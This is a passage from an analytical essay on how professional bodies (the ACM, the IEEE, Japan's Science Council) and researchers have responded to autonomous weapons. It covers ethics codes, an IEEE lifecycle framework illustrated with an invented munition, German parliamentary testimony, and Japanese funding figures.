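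The ACM was about to revise that code for the first time. Its Committee on Professional Ethics organised a task force under Don Gotterbarn, a specialist in computer ethics, with an executive committee of seven and 19 other members. Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues (2016), in *Making a Positive Impact*, introduced the first draft in the magazine's December issue. They explained that the 1992 code had shifted the ACM's emphasis from monitoring its members to teaching them how to make ethical decisions.

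The same issue contained a news article on whether people could trust autonomous weapons. Jack Ganssle, a reader in Maryland, found the combination "rather jarring". At least some ACM members presumably wrote the software for such weapons, and he could not see how an ideal of doing no harm applied to devices whose only purpose was to inflict it. Unless the ACM resolved this, he wrote, the code would be "aspirational at best".

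A second draft followed in 2017. The task force collected comments on it through an online forum, email, focus groups and workshops at two conferences (Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues, 2017, *ACM Code of Ethics*). Harry Foxwell, a combat veteran turned technologist and university teacher, complained in the magazine that the update "says nothing about the responsibilities of ACM members in defense industries". He wanted ethical guidelines for people who design automated weapons.

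The task force turned down requests for principles on particular technologies, including AI, because it thought members could derive what they needed from the general principles. It promised supporting material instead, which would be easier to update than the code.

Other commenters had the opposite worry from Foxwell's, that the principle on avoiding harm might rule out work for armed forces and the police, whose systems sometimes have to cause harm. The task force rewrote the guidance with this concern in mind and distinguished more sharply between intended and unintended harm. In the third draft, which appeared at the end of 2017, the preamble stated that computing professionals "must always support the public good" (ACM, 2017).

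The ACM Council, the association's governing body, adopted the code and its guidelines on 22 June 2018, which gives the code an official standing within the ACM that the magazine debate lacks.

### What the code requires of someone who builds weapons

None of the code's principles mentions weapons. The most relevant is Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", where ACM (2018) defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". If a system causes unintended harm, those responsible must undo or reduce it as far as possible. If the harm is intentional, they must "ensure that the harm is ethically justified". In both cases they must minimize it.

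A member who programs a drone to attack soldiers would therefore need a moral reason for the killing and would have to protect bystanders. Orders or a contract would not be enough, because under the guidance people can do harm while carrying out assigned duties. But the people who build the weapon also judge whether its harm is justified. Soon after the code came out, Becker (2018) argued in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* that the principle condones intentional harm too broadly, does not oblige those responsible to seek an outside judgment and is inconsistent with Principle 2.3.

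Under Principle 2.3, someone who wants to break a rule, such as a law or company policy, needs a "compelling ethical justification", should consider challenging the rule through existing channels first, and must accept responsibility afterwards. Oddly, the code spells out more steps for a programmer who defies an office policy than for one who designs a weapon. Becker's criticism seems right, although an outside judgment would not help much if it came from the defence ministry that ordered the weapon.

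The booklet in which the ACM published the code uses an invented case to illustrate when harm is justified. Security experts write a worm to destroy the servers of a company that knowingly hosts criminals. The analysis accepts this intended harm because the services are clearly malicious and other attempts to stop them have failed, but it says the experts should add precautions to protect the company's innocent customers. These conditions resemble the traditional ones for a just war.

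In one of the booklet's classroom exercises, a programmer called Pat has to write the guidance system for a "cave buster bomb" that destroys an area a kilometre across. Pat thinks rough aim is good enough and that Principle 1.2 allows the harm because it is intended. Students have to search the rest of the code of ethics for people Pat has forgotten and for further constraints. Pat's obvious mistake is careless work, although students could also conclude that nobody should build the bomb. The ACM would probably not have set the exercise this way if it regarded all weapons work as forbidden.

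Principle 2.5 may be a greater obstacle for autonomous weapons. It requires "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them often "as the system evolves in use, or it should not be deployed". Wallach had written that it is impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning. If he is right, a weapon that keeps learning in battle could not meet this requirement. A Harpy would be more likely to meet it, because its stored list of radar signals stays the same during a flight.

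The code also supports members who want to refuse weapons work. Under Principle 2.6, a professional's own "ethical judgment should be the final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment. Members who have considered the ethics and want to do the work can cite the same principle.

### The case of Q Industries

The supporting material includes ACM's *Automated Active Response Weaponry*, a case about an invented defence contractor called Q Industries. The company begins with robots that defuse bombs and drones that watch crowds, which its customers use in war zones and at peaceful protests. After some people attack the machines with rocks and guns, Q adds face recognition to record those present and identify possible threats. It soon lets the machines respond automatically with tear gas, pepper spray or acoustic weapons.

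Several governments then ask Q, in secret meetings, for machines that can kill, either by shooting known individuals or by releasing small explosives. When Q's leaders agree, several of its original engineers resign. Some had already warned that someone could tamper with the supposedly non-lethal weapons, for example by replacing the tear gas with poison. Q learns that the engineers plan to speak out and sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

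The ACM's analysis finds fault with Q under several principles:

| Principle | The ACM's objection |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Contribute to human well-being | Q's automated response could suppress free speech and free association |
| 1.2 Avoid harm | The "non-lethal" weapons would cause innocent people pain or death without due process |
| 1.4 Be fair | Governments could use the tools to discriminate |
| 1.6 Respect privacy | The machines record innocent bystanders |
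| 2.5 Evaluate risks | Q did not take extraordinary care with machine learning |
| 3.1 Put the public good first | Q's leaders failed to make people their central concern |

Q went wrong well before anyone asked it to build a machine that kills people. The most useful lesson in the case is that this was a "gradual process", which the analysis traces back to face recognition. An engineer who joined Q to build bomb-disposal robots never faced one dramatic choice, because each new feature solved a real problem with the last one. By the time the governments approached the company, it already had machines that identified people and used force on them.

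The analysis contains little about the lethal weapons themselves and no objection to machines, rather than people, deciding when to use force. If a police officer had to press a button before each burst of tear gas, most of the complaints in the table would still apply. Q is also easy to criticize because it sells to governments that might use its machines on protesters. Little in the case would apply to a company whose autonomous weapon had been carefully tested and attacked only enemy tanks.

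The ACM's analysis concludes that the engineers were right to warn the public and that breaking their agreements was "ethically justified". The ACM also considers Q's lawsuit justified and expects the engineers to accept the consequences. This expectation comes from Principle 2.3 and resembles civil disobedience, in which people break a rule openly and accept the punishment.

The ACM is right to tell engineers that they may lose in court. Calling the lawsuit justified is harder to defend, since Q is suing people whom the ACM considers right to speak. "Lawful" would have been a better word. The analysis also stretches the code a little. Principle 1.7 lets professionals disclose evidence that someone has violated the code, but only to "appropriate authorities", and these engineers wanted to address the public. The ACM justifies public disclosure partly by citing Principle 2.7, which encourages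 professionals to share technical knowledge and raise awareness of computing's effects. A real engineer would be wise to consult a lawyer before relying on this reading.

### Enforcement and the ACM's official stance

The ACM wrote the code for everyone who works in computing, including students, but it can discipline only its own members. Principle 4.2 describes violations as inconsistent with membership and says members who notice a violation "should consider reporting" it. The ACM may then take remedial action under a separate enforcement policy.

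In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but added, "It didn't happen a lot." He said the ACM now preferred to talk to people and companies and help them repair the harm. As an example of a penalty, he said an organisation that let an employee keep bullying people at a conference might not be invited back.

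Bullying is also much easier to judge than weapons work. To punish a member for programming an autonomous drone, the ACM would have to rule that the harm was unjustified, and its members in different countries would probably disagree about that as much as IEEE members would. The ACM would probably avoid such a ruling unless the facts were as bad as those in Q's case.

The code thus does not forbid work on autonomous weapons, but it requires members to justify the harm such weapons are meant to do, and some projects could not meet that requirement. Unlike the drafts of the IEEE's weapons committee, it does not require a person to approve each attack.

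It is unclear whether the ACM has also adopted a separate position statement on these weapons. Neither the code nor the Q Industries case cites one, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Goose wrote in 2015 that Stuart Russell had told diplomats in Geneva that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the subject, but he did not name them.

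## The IEEE's framework for human decisions in military systems, 2024

Under the ACM's code, each member should justify the harm her work may do, but a weapon is the work of many people, most of whom never see it used. In October 2024 a research group at the IEEE Standards Association published a white paper that divides the life of a military system into nine stages, each with its own decisions. Its central claim is that people shape a weapon's behaviour long before anyone launches it. Armies and governments therefore need to assign responsibility to people at every stage, not only to the person who gives the order to fire.

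### Where the group came from

The Standards Association left the weapons chapter out of its 2019 guidelines, but in 2020 it convened a new expert group to consider how engineers could put principles for autonomous weapons into practice. Ariel Conn, who led the group, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *How Can We Talk About Autonomous Weapons?* that the group's 2021 report had identified over 60 challenges. She added that CCW delegates at their July 2022 meeting had repeatedly asked for a better understanding of the technical issues throughout a weapon's life.

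A second group then wrote the white paper. HCSS (2024), a think tank in The Hague, lists Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark as the group's co-chair. Bode is a scholar of international relations who studies how military practice changes the norms on using force. Her expertise is relevant because many of the decisions in the white paper belong to ministers, lawyers and commanders. The group drew on published research in the natural and social sciences.

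IEEE's white paper *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) builds on the 2021 report and on *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE's summary dates the latter to 2019 but links to the second draft, from 2017, which has a weapons chapter that the 2019 edition lacks. The summary, which contains no condemnations, describes the framework as a "granular means" of identifying what engineers must consider to meet legal requirements, inform ethical debate and determine who is responsible.

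The white paper is a committee report, not a standard that suppliers can comply with or violate. IEEE lists no standards from this working group and no projects to write one. However, IEEE's online library labels the white paper "IEEE Standard", and a reseller offers the 63-page document as an international technical standard.

### Nine stages and an invented weapon

Bode's team later used the nine stages to organise a handbook for militaries, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The first stage comes before development, when a government decides whether it wants the system, and the last is the system's review, reuse or retirement. The IEEE group wrote that many stages "may start or end at around the same time", and it treated risk assessment as continuous.

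Engineers already used the word "lifecycle" for narrower processes. The lifecycle of a machine-learning model usually runs from collecting data to maintaining the finished program, and a procurement lifecycle covers a purchase. The IEEE model also includes political decisions, the training of soldiers and the attack itself.

The handbook adds recommended practices for each stage. These come from Bode's team and the 49 people it consulted, not from IEEE, but they show what the people involved in each stage might have to do.

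The Wren, a weapon invented for this example, is a loitering munition like the Harpy, but it uses a camera to look for mobile rocket launchers and attacks them without human approval. Its planners assume that any lorry carrying a rack of long tubes is a launcher. That is true in the desert where they expect to fight, but elsewhere, well-drilling companies carry their pipes on very similar lorries.

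### From planning to purchase

Before development begins, political leaders and senior officers decide what the weapon is for. The AutoPractices Project wants them to write down where forces may use it, against which kinds of target, and which uses are unsuitable. They also decide how much risk to accept, how people can intervene, and how long the system can stay in service before retesting. They need to ask engineers whether a sensor can tell the intended targets from everything else in the area, and lawyers whether everything that fits the target description would be a lawful target.

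The Wren's planners write "lorries carrying long tubes" when they mean "rocket launchers". A camera can find such lorries, but the law allows an attack only if they are rocket launchers. The handbook recommends writing down the objectives because this should expose faulty assumptions, but it will work here only if a reader knows that lorries also carry long pipes for wells. An aid worker who has lived in the region probably knows this and a ministry lawyer may not, so the planners have a practical reason to consult outsiders.

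During research and development, engineers choose the training data and design the interface that operators will use. The handbook calls for them to record gaps and biases in the data and to make sure that others read and understand the record. It also calls for future users to help design the interface.

The Wren's engineers collect thousands of photographs of launchers and ordinary lorries, but none of drilling lorries, because the specification does not mention them. A program with only two categories has to put a drilling lorry in one of them, and the tubes make "launcher" more likely. The engineers could catch the mistake by asking what else looks like a launcher. They could also design the program to hold off when an object resembles nothing in its data, but this is difficult because such programs often assign high confidence to their classifications of unfamiliar objects.

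The third stage is procurement and acquisition. Officials have to check that the weapon does what the planners intended, and the handbook recommends that they ask users how much human intervention the job needs.

Suppose a second country buys the Wren. It faces the same launchers, but its farms depend on wells. The assumption about tubes that held for the first country is now false, although the code is unchanged. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires a legal review of weapons that a state buys, so the buyer's lawyers cannot simply rely on the seller's review. They need the engineers' record of the training data, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret. The buyer has the most power to obtain that record before signing the contract.

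### Testing and training

The fourth stage covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether that is what the army needs. The Wren passes verification because it finds lorries carrying long tubes, as specified, so only validation can reveal the fault.

Even then, the testers need vehicles like those the program will encounter, in similar proportions. Suppose they show the program 100 launchers and 100 ordinary lorries, and it selects 90 launchers and one lorry. About 99% of its selections are correct. The second country then sends Wrens to a district with 10 launchers and 40 drilling lorries, and the program mistakes half the drilling lorries for launchers. It selects nine launchers and 20 drilling lorries, so more than two-thirds of its selections are wrong. The test figure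 was accurate for the vehicles in the test, but those included no drilling lorries and only one lorry for every launcher, while the district has four.

The law sets no acceptable error rate, so testers have to explain to lawyers and commanders what a system's error rate means for a particular place. The handbook says lawyers, ethicists and operators should take part in the tests. It also recommends independent audits and warns against trusting the seller's claims too much.

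Jack Shanahan is a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025) called for even tougher tests, with independent "red teams" that try to make a system fail, and with the hardware, software and AI tested together. A red team would probably be the best safeguard against the Wren's mistake, because its members do not have to share the designers' idea of what a launcher looks like.

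In the fifth stage, trainers prepare the people who will work with the system. The handbook recommends that these trainees practise checking the machine's output and learn how people come to trust machines too much or too little. Shanahan proposed that the Pentagon assess "human readiness levels" alongside the usual technology readiness levels, arguing that people have often made up for poor preparation by intervening a great deal. They will have less chance to do so with fast autonomous systems.

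If the Wren's crews practise on a range where every lorry with tubes is a launcher, they will come to believe that the machine is always right. Including a drilling lorry in one exercise would correct that. It would also help with the legal question at this stage, which is whether a commander will know enough about the weapon to judge when its use is lawful.

### Politics, command and attack

Political and strategic considerations come sixth in the list, although a government has to think about them from the beginning. Political leaders need to understand the system's capabilities and limits, whether it might escalate a conflict, and how an enemy will respond. An enemy who learns what the Wren is designed to detect might load pipes onto old lorries to waste the munitions, or cover its launchers with canvas. Either tactic would make the testers' figures out of date. If the drilling companies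 come from a neutral neighbouring country, one mistake could also widen the war. Ministers are unlikely to find the software fault, but they can forbid the use of the Wren near the border.

At the operational level, a senior commander and her staff plan the campaign. They choose where and when units may use the weapon and set the rules for attacks. The handbook advises them to stay, as far as possible, within the circumstances the planners anticipated. A staff officer who compares the planners' document with a map showing dozens of wells has good reason to stop, and she may be the last person with several hours to think about it.

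The eighth stage is tactical employment, when a unit launches the weapon. Shanahan wrote that commanders must know whether they can recall, divert or neutralise a weapon after launch, and how. The lieutenant who launches the Wren has an order, an area on a map and a report of launchers there. The enemy has jammed the radio link, and the Wren dives on a drilling lorry and kills its two occupants. With a working link, the lieutenant might have noticed the drill on the video and called off the attack.

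The final stage is a review, which relies on records the unit should have kept. The handbook suggests a recorder like an airliner's black box. Analysts compare what happened with the risks the planners accepted, report their findings to the developers, and advise commanders whether to keep using the system, update it or retire it. In the Wren's case, the last seconds of stored video show pipes. The army should suspend all its Wrens as well as discipline the lieutenant, because every Wren has the same fault. The lawyers need to establish whether anyone committed a crime and whether the state owes the families compensation.

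An investigation that started with the launch would focus on the lieutenant, who had the least time and very little information. The IEEE model's greatest practical value seems to be that it directs investigators to seven earlier stages at which someone could have noticed the mistake.

But when many people could have caught a mistake, each can assume that someone else checked. The engineers trusted the specification, the buyers trusted the engineers, and the staff trusted the tests. A list of stages prevents this only if a named person at each stage must confirm that the assumption about targets still holds. The two senior reviews under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 might catch the planners' error, but they would come too early to catch an enemy's new disguise.

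### Can earlier decisions replace a decision to attack?

People made decisions about the Wren at every stage, but nobody decided to attack the drilling lorry. A government could still claim that humans controlled the weapon throughout. A US Army monograph of January 2026 argues that humans always control such weapons because humans design them and give them their tasks. The IEEE framework's list of nine stages of human involvement makes that argument sound more convincing, although a government could make it without the framework, since the Pentagon's directive already lets commanders exercise their judgment before launch.

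The argument would also apply to landmines, since people design them and decide where to lay them. If those decisions were enough for human control, requiring such control would not rule out any weapon.

It also confuses general decisions with particular ones. An engineer can decide that a program should look for launchers, but she cannot judge whether destroying one launcher justifies the danger to a bus that will stop beside it six years later. The first Additional Protocol makes such judgments the duty of those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff officer and perhaps the lieutenant, but hardly the engineer.

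Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Bode's own research. Her AutoNorms project studied how armed forces design, operate and train people to use weapons with autonomous functions. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the project found that, in the absence of agreed law, military practice has produced a norm under which a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force is seen as "appropriate" and "normal". If armies are already lowering the standard, a framework that counts design and procurement as human involvement could help them justify doing so.

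In his paper, Shanahan expects that people will be less and less able to intervene while autonomous systems are operating, and he gives this as a reason for a rigorous lifecycle approach. In his proposal, the earlier stages partly make up for lost control at the end, which is what the critics fear. He also wants the Pentagon to determine when delegating force to AI "crosses an ethical line", so he does not treat the matter as settled.

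In a 2025 journal article, *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues argued that armed forces should build in human agency from before development through the review after use. On this view, early decisions supplement the decisions people make during an attack rather than replace them. For example, the planners' limits on where the Wren may fly give the lieutenant a better chance of predicting what it will hit. The *Map of Practices* (2025), from the same team's AutoPractices Project, begins with the theme that AI should not replace human decisions, "especially on the use of force".

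The 2026 handbook makes the reply more precise by defining human agency as three capacities:

1. to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context;
2. to deliberate and choose a suitable action in time;
3. to act in a way that can affect the system's use.

This test is hard for the person who launches a weapon to meet. The lieutenant lacked the first capacity because she did not know that the Wren confuses pipes with rockets, and she also lacked the third after the enemy jammed the link. The case contradicts the claim that humans always control such weapons, because the designers' earlier choices did not give anyone these capacities when the Wren found the lorry.

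The definition has a loophole, however, because it applies to different groups of people across the lifecycle, not only to users. A government could argue that all three capacities were present because the engineers understood the Wren, the staff deliberated and the lieutenant acted, even though no single person had all three.

The handbook's recommendations also focus mostly on the early stages. Of the 49 practices it assigns to particular stages, 36 belong to the first five and only six to command and attack. Those six include staying within the anticipated circumstances, keeping records, and using whatever means of intervention the planners chose for that level of risk, but none requires a person to approve each attack. IEEE's weapons committee was much stricter in 2016, when it demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. Bode's team also noticed the imbalance. Some of the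 people it consulted thought the definition focused on the moment of use, yet most of their suggestions concerned earlier stages.

That emphasis makes sense because a lieutenant with ten seconds cannot repair a bad specification that a planner could have fixed over a year. *Losing the Loop*, an article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, makes a related point. If identifiable mechanisms push human judgment out of operations, designers can look for those mechanisms and counteract them, but only before the attack.

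The reply accurately describes what Bode and her colleagues want, but a government could still use the lifecycle as an excuse. One way to prevent this would be to require that, for every attack, at least one identifiable person has all three capacities. She would not have to approve every shot. A staff officer who knew about the pipes could send a Wren over a valley without wells for twenty minutes if she could recall it. She would not meet the requirement if she sent it over the whole district for a day, however carefully others had designed and bought the weapon.

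### Who has used the framework

The clearest example of the IEEE model in use is the AutoPractices Project, which adopted it as its foundation in January 2026. Bode led the project and Conn was on the team, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement. But the project did take the model to a wider group, collecting views through surveys, interviews and workshops from people in technical, military, legal and political fields in every region of the world. They took part in a personal capacity and did not commit their governments to anything.

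Shanahan was one of the participants. In a September 2025 paper, he recommended that the Pentagon adopt a framework with nine stages, in the same order as IEEE's. Seven have nearly identical names, including the awkward "review, reuse, and/or retire", and the other two differ by a few words. He did not mention IEEE, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and he very likely took the list from the white paper or from people who worked on it.

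Shanahan wrote the paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, as advice on the 2025 National Defense Strategy. He presented the lifecycle as a way to keep an advantage over China and Russia and to deploy autonomous systems faster, whereas IEEE had described its framework as a guide to legal requirements, ethical discussion and responsibility. The same nine stages can serve either purpose because they identify where people make decisions but not what those people should decide. The paper gives Shanahan's personal view and is not evidence that the Pentagon accepted it.

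The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) published a report in the same month. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), its core idea is that armed forces must integrate ethical and legal compliance "from the earliest stage of development" and throughout the lifecycle, which is close to IEEE's central claim. However, GC REAIM's *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025) lists Bode and Conn among its expert advisers, so the similarity does not show that the white paper persuaded anyone new.

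Another adviser, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, directs the Australian army's office for robotic and autonomous systems. In a policy note, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) defined responsible AI as systems whose actions people can trace and account for throughout their lifecycle, and attributed the decisions to humans, not machines. The note shows that a serving officer found the approach useful, but not that the Australian army has adopted IEEE's nine stages.

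There is less evidence that the white paper influenced UN delegates. In a 2025 submission to the UN, AutoNorms called for human oversight and agency throughout the process of choosing and attacking targets, but this was the researchers' own advocacy. The expert group in Geneva had also recognised in its 2019 guiding principles that people and machines may interact at various stages of a weapon's life, so a later diplomatic text that mentions the lifecycle may not have drawn on IEEE's work.

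"Lifecycle" still means different things to different people. A buyer who thinks it begins with a contract, for example, will not look for a faulty assumption that planners made two years earlier. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, June 2026) tried to bring these meanings together. Its four authors, including Bode, came from law, engineering, political theory and international relations.

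## What changed in government policy and among researchers

An official document's resemblance to a society's report is not enough to show that the report influenced it. In 2018, for example, the EU's rules on automated decisions resembled such a report but were not influenced by it.

A citation is the weakest evidence of a society's influence, since an official who lists its report in a footnote may not have read it. An invitation to testify is stronger evidence because a parliament or government has set aside time to listen, although it may hear every side and follow none. A policy that adopts a society's wording is stronger still if the wording is distinctive. Almost everyone asks for "transparency", so finding that word in a policy proves very little. The strongest evidence is changed conduct, such as a laboratory turning down a contract it would otherwise have accepted. Showing this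 requires checking that the society's advice came first and that nothing else explains the refusal.

Most of the evidence about governments and autonomous weapons shows only that experts testified. Muffy Calder was among the experts who spoke to a House of Lords committee in 2023. That December the committee asked the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The UN Secretary-General invited views from scientists as well as states for a 2024 report. The UN reproduces such submissions largely as it receives them, so a society's name in a UN document may show only that someone at the society sent a submission.

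No known UN paper or national policy takes its wording from an ACM, IEEE or AAAI text on weapons. However, the Geneva talks have produced so many papers that one could easily have been missed.

### Scientific advice in the German parliament

In Germany, both the advice and the policy are on record. On 6 November 2019, a subcommittee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, held a public session on autonomous weapons. Jürgen Altmann, the Dortmund physicist who helped found ICRAC, submitted five pages of written evidence.

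In his evidence, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, Altmann (2019) argued that diplomats had concentrated on whether the weapons could comply with the law of war and had neglected whether they would make war more likely. He wrote that armies wanted autonomy for fighting an enemy of about equal strength and did not need it against weak opponents, against whom their remotely piloted drones were already safe.

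Suppose two such enemies have fleets of autonomous aircraft patrolling a few kilometres apart during a crisis. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, so each side has to program its aircraft to react at once or risk losing them. If one computer mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile's exhaust, it fires in response to an attack that never happened, and the war begins. A human supervisor could hardly make a responsible decision in seven seconds, and if she held the aircraft back during a real attack, she would lose them. A nuclear missile, by comparison, takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. The two sides also can never test their programs against each other, so neither can predict how the programs will interact.

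The scenario is plausible, but Altmann's evidence for it is indirect. He relied on the dozen or so known false alarms about nuclear missiles during the Cold War, and on share-trading programs that cause a crash by reacting to each other. Governments could also reduce this danger by agreeing to keep their fleets further apart, though these agreements are hardest to reach in a crisis.

Altmann also criticized Germany's definition of autonomous weapons. Since 2014 the defence ministry had counted weapons as autonomous only if they were meant primarily to kill people, acted without any human influence, and learned. In Geneva in 2018, German diplomats added that such weapons must also be able to develop self-awareness. The Harpy may meet the condition about human influence, but it fails the others because it attacks radars, doesn't learn, and has no self-awareness.

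Such a definition lets a government condemn autonomous weapons without giving up any that engineers know how to build. In 2018, Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, asked the UN General Assembly to support outlawing fully autonomous weapons "before it is too late". But by October 2019, his diplomats in Geneva had not joined the 30 countries that wanted a binding ban. Austria was the only EU member among them. Altmann recommended the Red Cross's definition, which is close to the usual one and lacks these extra conditions. States could then explicitly exempt short-range defences such as the Phalanx.

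The Bundestag had also commissioned a much longer study from its Office of Technology Assessment, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs. Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl wrote the study, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, which the Bundestag published in October 2020 with a preface by the chair of the research committee and six other members, one from each parliamentary group.

Grünwald and Kehl observed that a state's preferred definition of an autonomous weapon usually reflects its negotiating position, so they used a loose description instead. They described an autonomous weapon as one that carries out tasks under little or no human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex environment. They concluded that no existing weapon strictly met this description, though several were forerunners. They also found the phrase "human in the loop" far too crude for settling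 who is responsible for an attack. The options they set out for Germany were to make full use of the CCW and to widen its efforts beyond it.

German policy changed somewhat afterwards. The coalition parties' promise in November 2021 to reject weapons entirely outside human control is poor evidence of this, because the previous coalition had promised nearly the same in early 2018, before either document appeared. Better evidence is a paper submitted to the CCW in 2022, in which Germany and six other European countries proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The paper did not make learning or self-awareness a condition.

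Altmann had publicly criticised those two conditions beforehand, so he may have had some influence. But he was far from the only critic of the German definition, and a text that seven governments negotiate seldom keeps one country's peculiarities. The new wording also falls short of what he wanted, because an officer who launches a Harpy over a chosen area can say that it is not completely outside human control. The German case therefore goes beyond testimony, perhaps to a change in wording, but nobody has shown that a scientist caused that change.

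### What AI researchers say about weapons work

Surveys give a better idea of what most researchers think than the 2015 open letter does. In the autumn of 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 responded, or 17% of those contacted. A majority strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents objected less to work on other military uses of AI, and least to work on logistics software.

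A response rate of 17% is normal for such a survey, but the respondents may not represent everyone invited. If 60% of them oppose something, they make up only about a tenth of the people invited, and people with strong views on ethics may be more likely to answer questions about it.

A second survey, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2020, asked 160 AI professionals in the United States how they felt about Pentagon-funded AI projects. About a quarter were negative, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and neutral. The two results are compatible, because the Georgetown question covered everything from hospital records to drones, whereas Zhang and her colleagues asked about autonomous weapons by name. Quoting either figure as researchers' opinion of "military AI" leaves out which uses the survey asked about.

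Both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which changed many Europeans' minds about arms research. AAAI's 2025 survey is more recent, but its published summary has no figure for weapons, so it doesn't show whether the opposition of 2019 has lasted.

In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. ICRAC collected signatures from more than a thousand academics who supported them. Within about two months, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then promised not to design AI for weapons.

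Google changed its conduct, almost certainly because of the protest. The employees, some of whom resigned, were mainly responsible, because Google needed them more than it needed the academics' approval. KAIST had given in to a boycott that April for a similar reason. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google's promise did not last. The protest changed who did the work for some years but probably did not prevent it from being done.

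### Japan's academy and military research

The best figures on researchers' conduct come from Japan, where a national academy took a clear position on military research and a ministry counted what researchers did before and after. The figures cover military research of every kind, from new materials to lasers, and do not show how much of it involved autonomous weapons or AI.

The Science Council of Japan is an academy founded in 1949. In 1950 its members vowed never to engage in scientific research for war, out of remorse for scientists' part in the Second World War. They renewed the vow in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry's procurement agency began to offer universities, companies and public institutes money for basic research that might be useful for defence equipment, and the council had to decide whether its vows applied.

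The Science Council of Japan set up a committee of 15 in June 2016. Komorida, a member, lists the questions the committee discussed at its monthly meetings in *The Socience Counsil of Japan on ATLA research fund, Ministry of Defense*. Members asked what had changed since 1950 and 1967, how to treat dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses), and how defence money would affect the openness of science and research as a whole. They also asked whether the individual scientist or the university should judge if a project is proper.

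Atsushi Sugita, a political scientist, chaired the committee. Its members included engineers, physicians, a physicist and legal scholars, as well as Takashi Onishi, whose university had won one of the ministry's first grants. The committee was much more varied than AAAI's first panel or IEEE's weapons committee.

The committee settled its position on 7 March 2017. Sugita told reporters that relaxing the policy might be taken as a licence for purposes that nobody could later control, according to The Japan Times. The newspaper expected the council's general assembly to take up the matter in April, but the Executive Council adopted the text on 24 March. The text is therefore a full position statement, although the wider membership had not voted on it. The council had 210 members and claims to represent roughly 840,000 scientists, a figure the newspaper reported as its membership.

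The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirms the two earlier vows and finds "many problems" with the ministry's programme. The council objected that the ministry chose projects for their likely use in defence equipment, and that its officials, not outside experts, supervised the work. It feared that the government would steer research and keep results secret. The ministry says that outside experts select the projects, that officials do not interfere with the content, and that researchers may publish freely. The two accounts are partly about different stages, since outside experts can select a project that officials then supervise.

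The statement has no legal force, and the council did not tell universities to refuse the money. It asked each university to set up a system for reviewing, on technical and ethical grounds, proposals that might serve military purposes, and it asked academic societies to write guidelines for their fields. Addressing universities was shrewd because they decide whether a professor may sign a contract, whereas the ACM's code relies on the individual programmer's conscience.

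The yearly figures up to 2025 come from the Japanese defence ministry's *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), a notice on applications to the programme. The 2026 figure for universities comes from Sekai Nippo's *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a newspaper column on dual-use research, and the 2026 total comes from An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, a Vietnamese news report. "Universities" includes technical colleges and shared research institutes.

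| Fiscal year | Applications from universities | All applications | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 53% |
| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 52% |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 21% |
| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 16% |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 8% |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 13% |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 11% |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 19% |
| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 22% |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 36% |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 52% |

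The statement does not explain the whole fall from 58 to 9 in the second column, because the largest drop came in 2016, the year before the statement. Companies and public institutes also submitted far fewer applications that year, so the cause was probably something that affected all applicants. They may have been discouraged because the ministry had funded only nine of the 109 proposals in the first round.

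Universities' share of applications hardly changed in 2016 but fell sharply in 2017, when the programme's budget rose from ¥600 million to ¥11 billion. The larger budget drew more applications from companies, which rose from 10 to 55, and from public institutes, which rose from 11 to 27, while universities submitted 22, down from 23. Over the next three years universities' applications fell to nine, even as the total recovered. Something was holding back universities in particular, and the obvious explanation is the council's statement and the long public argument that preceded it.

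Other explanations are possible. Larger grants may have suited companies better. The figures on selected projects in the defence ministry's *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要* also imply that the ministry chose none of the 22 university proposals in 2017, which is unlikely to have encouraged professors to apply again. But one case offers strong, direct evidence of the council's influence. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up the remaining money for a project on using bubbles to reduce the drag on ships, which the ministry had funded since 2016, and cited the council's statement as a reason.

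### Why the applications came back

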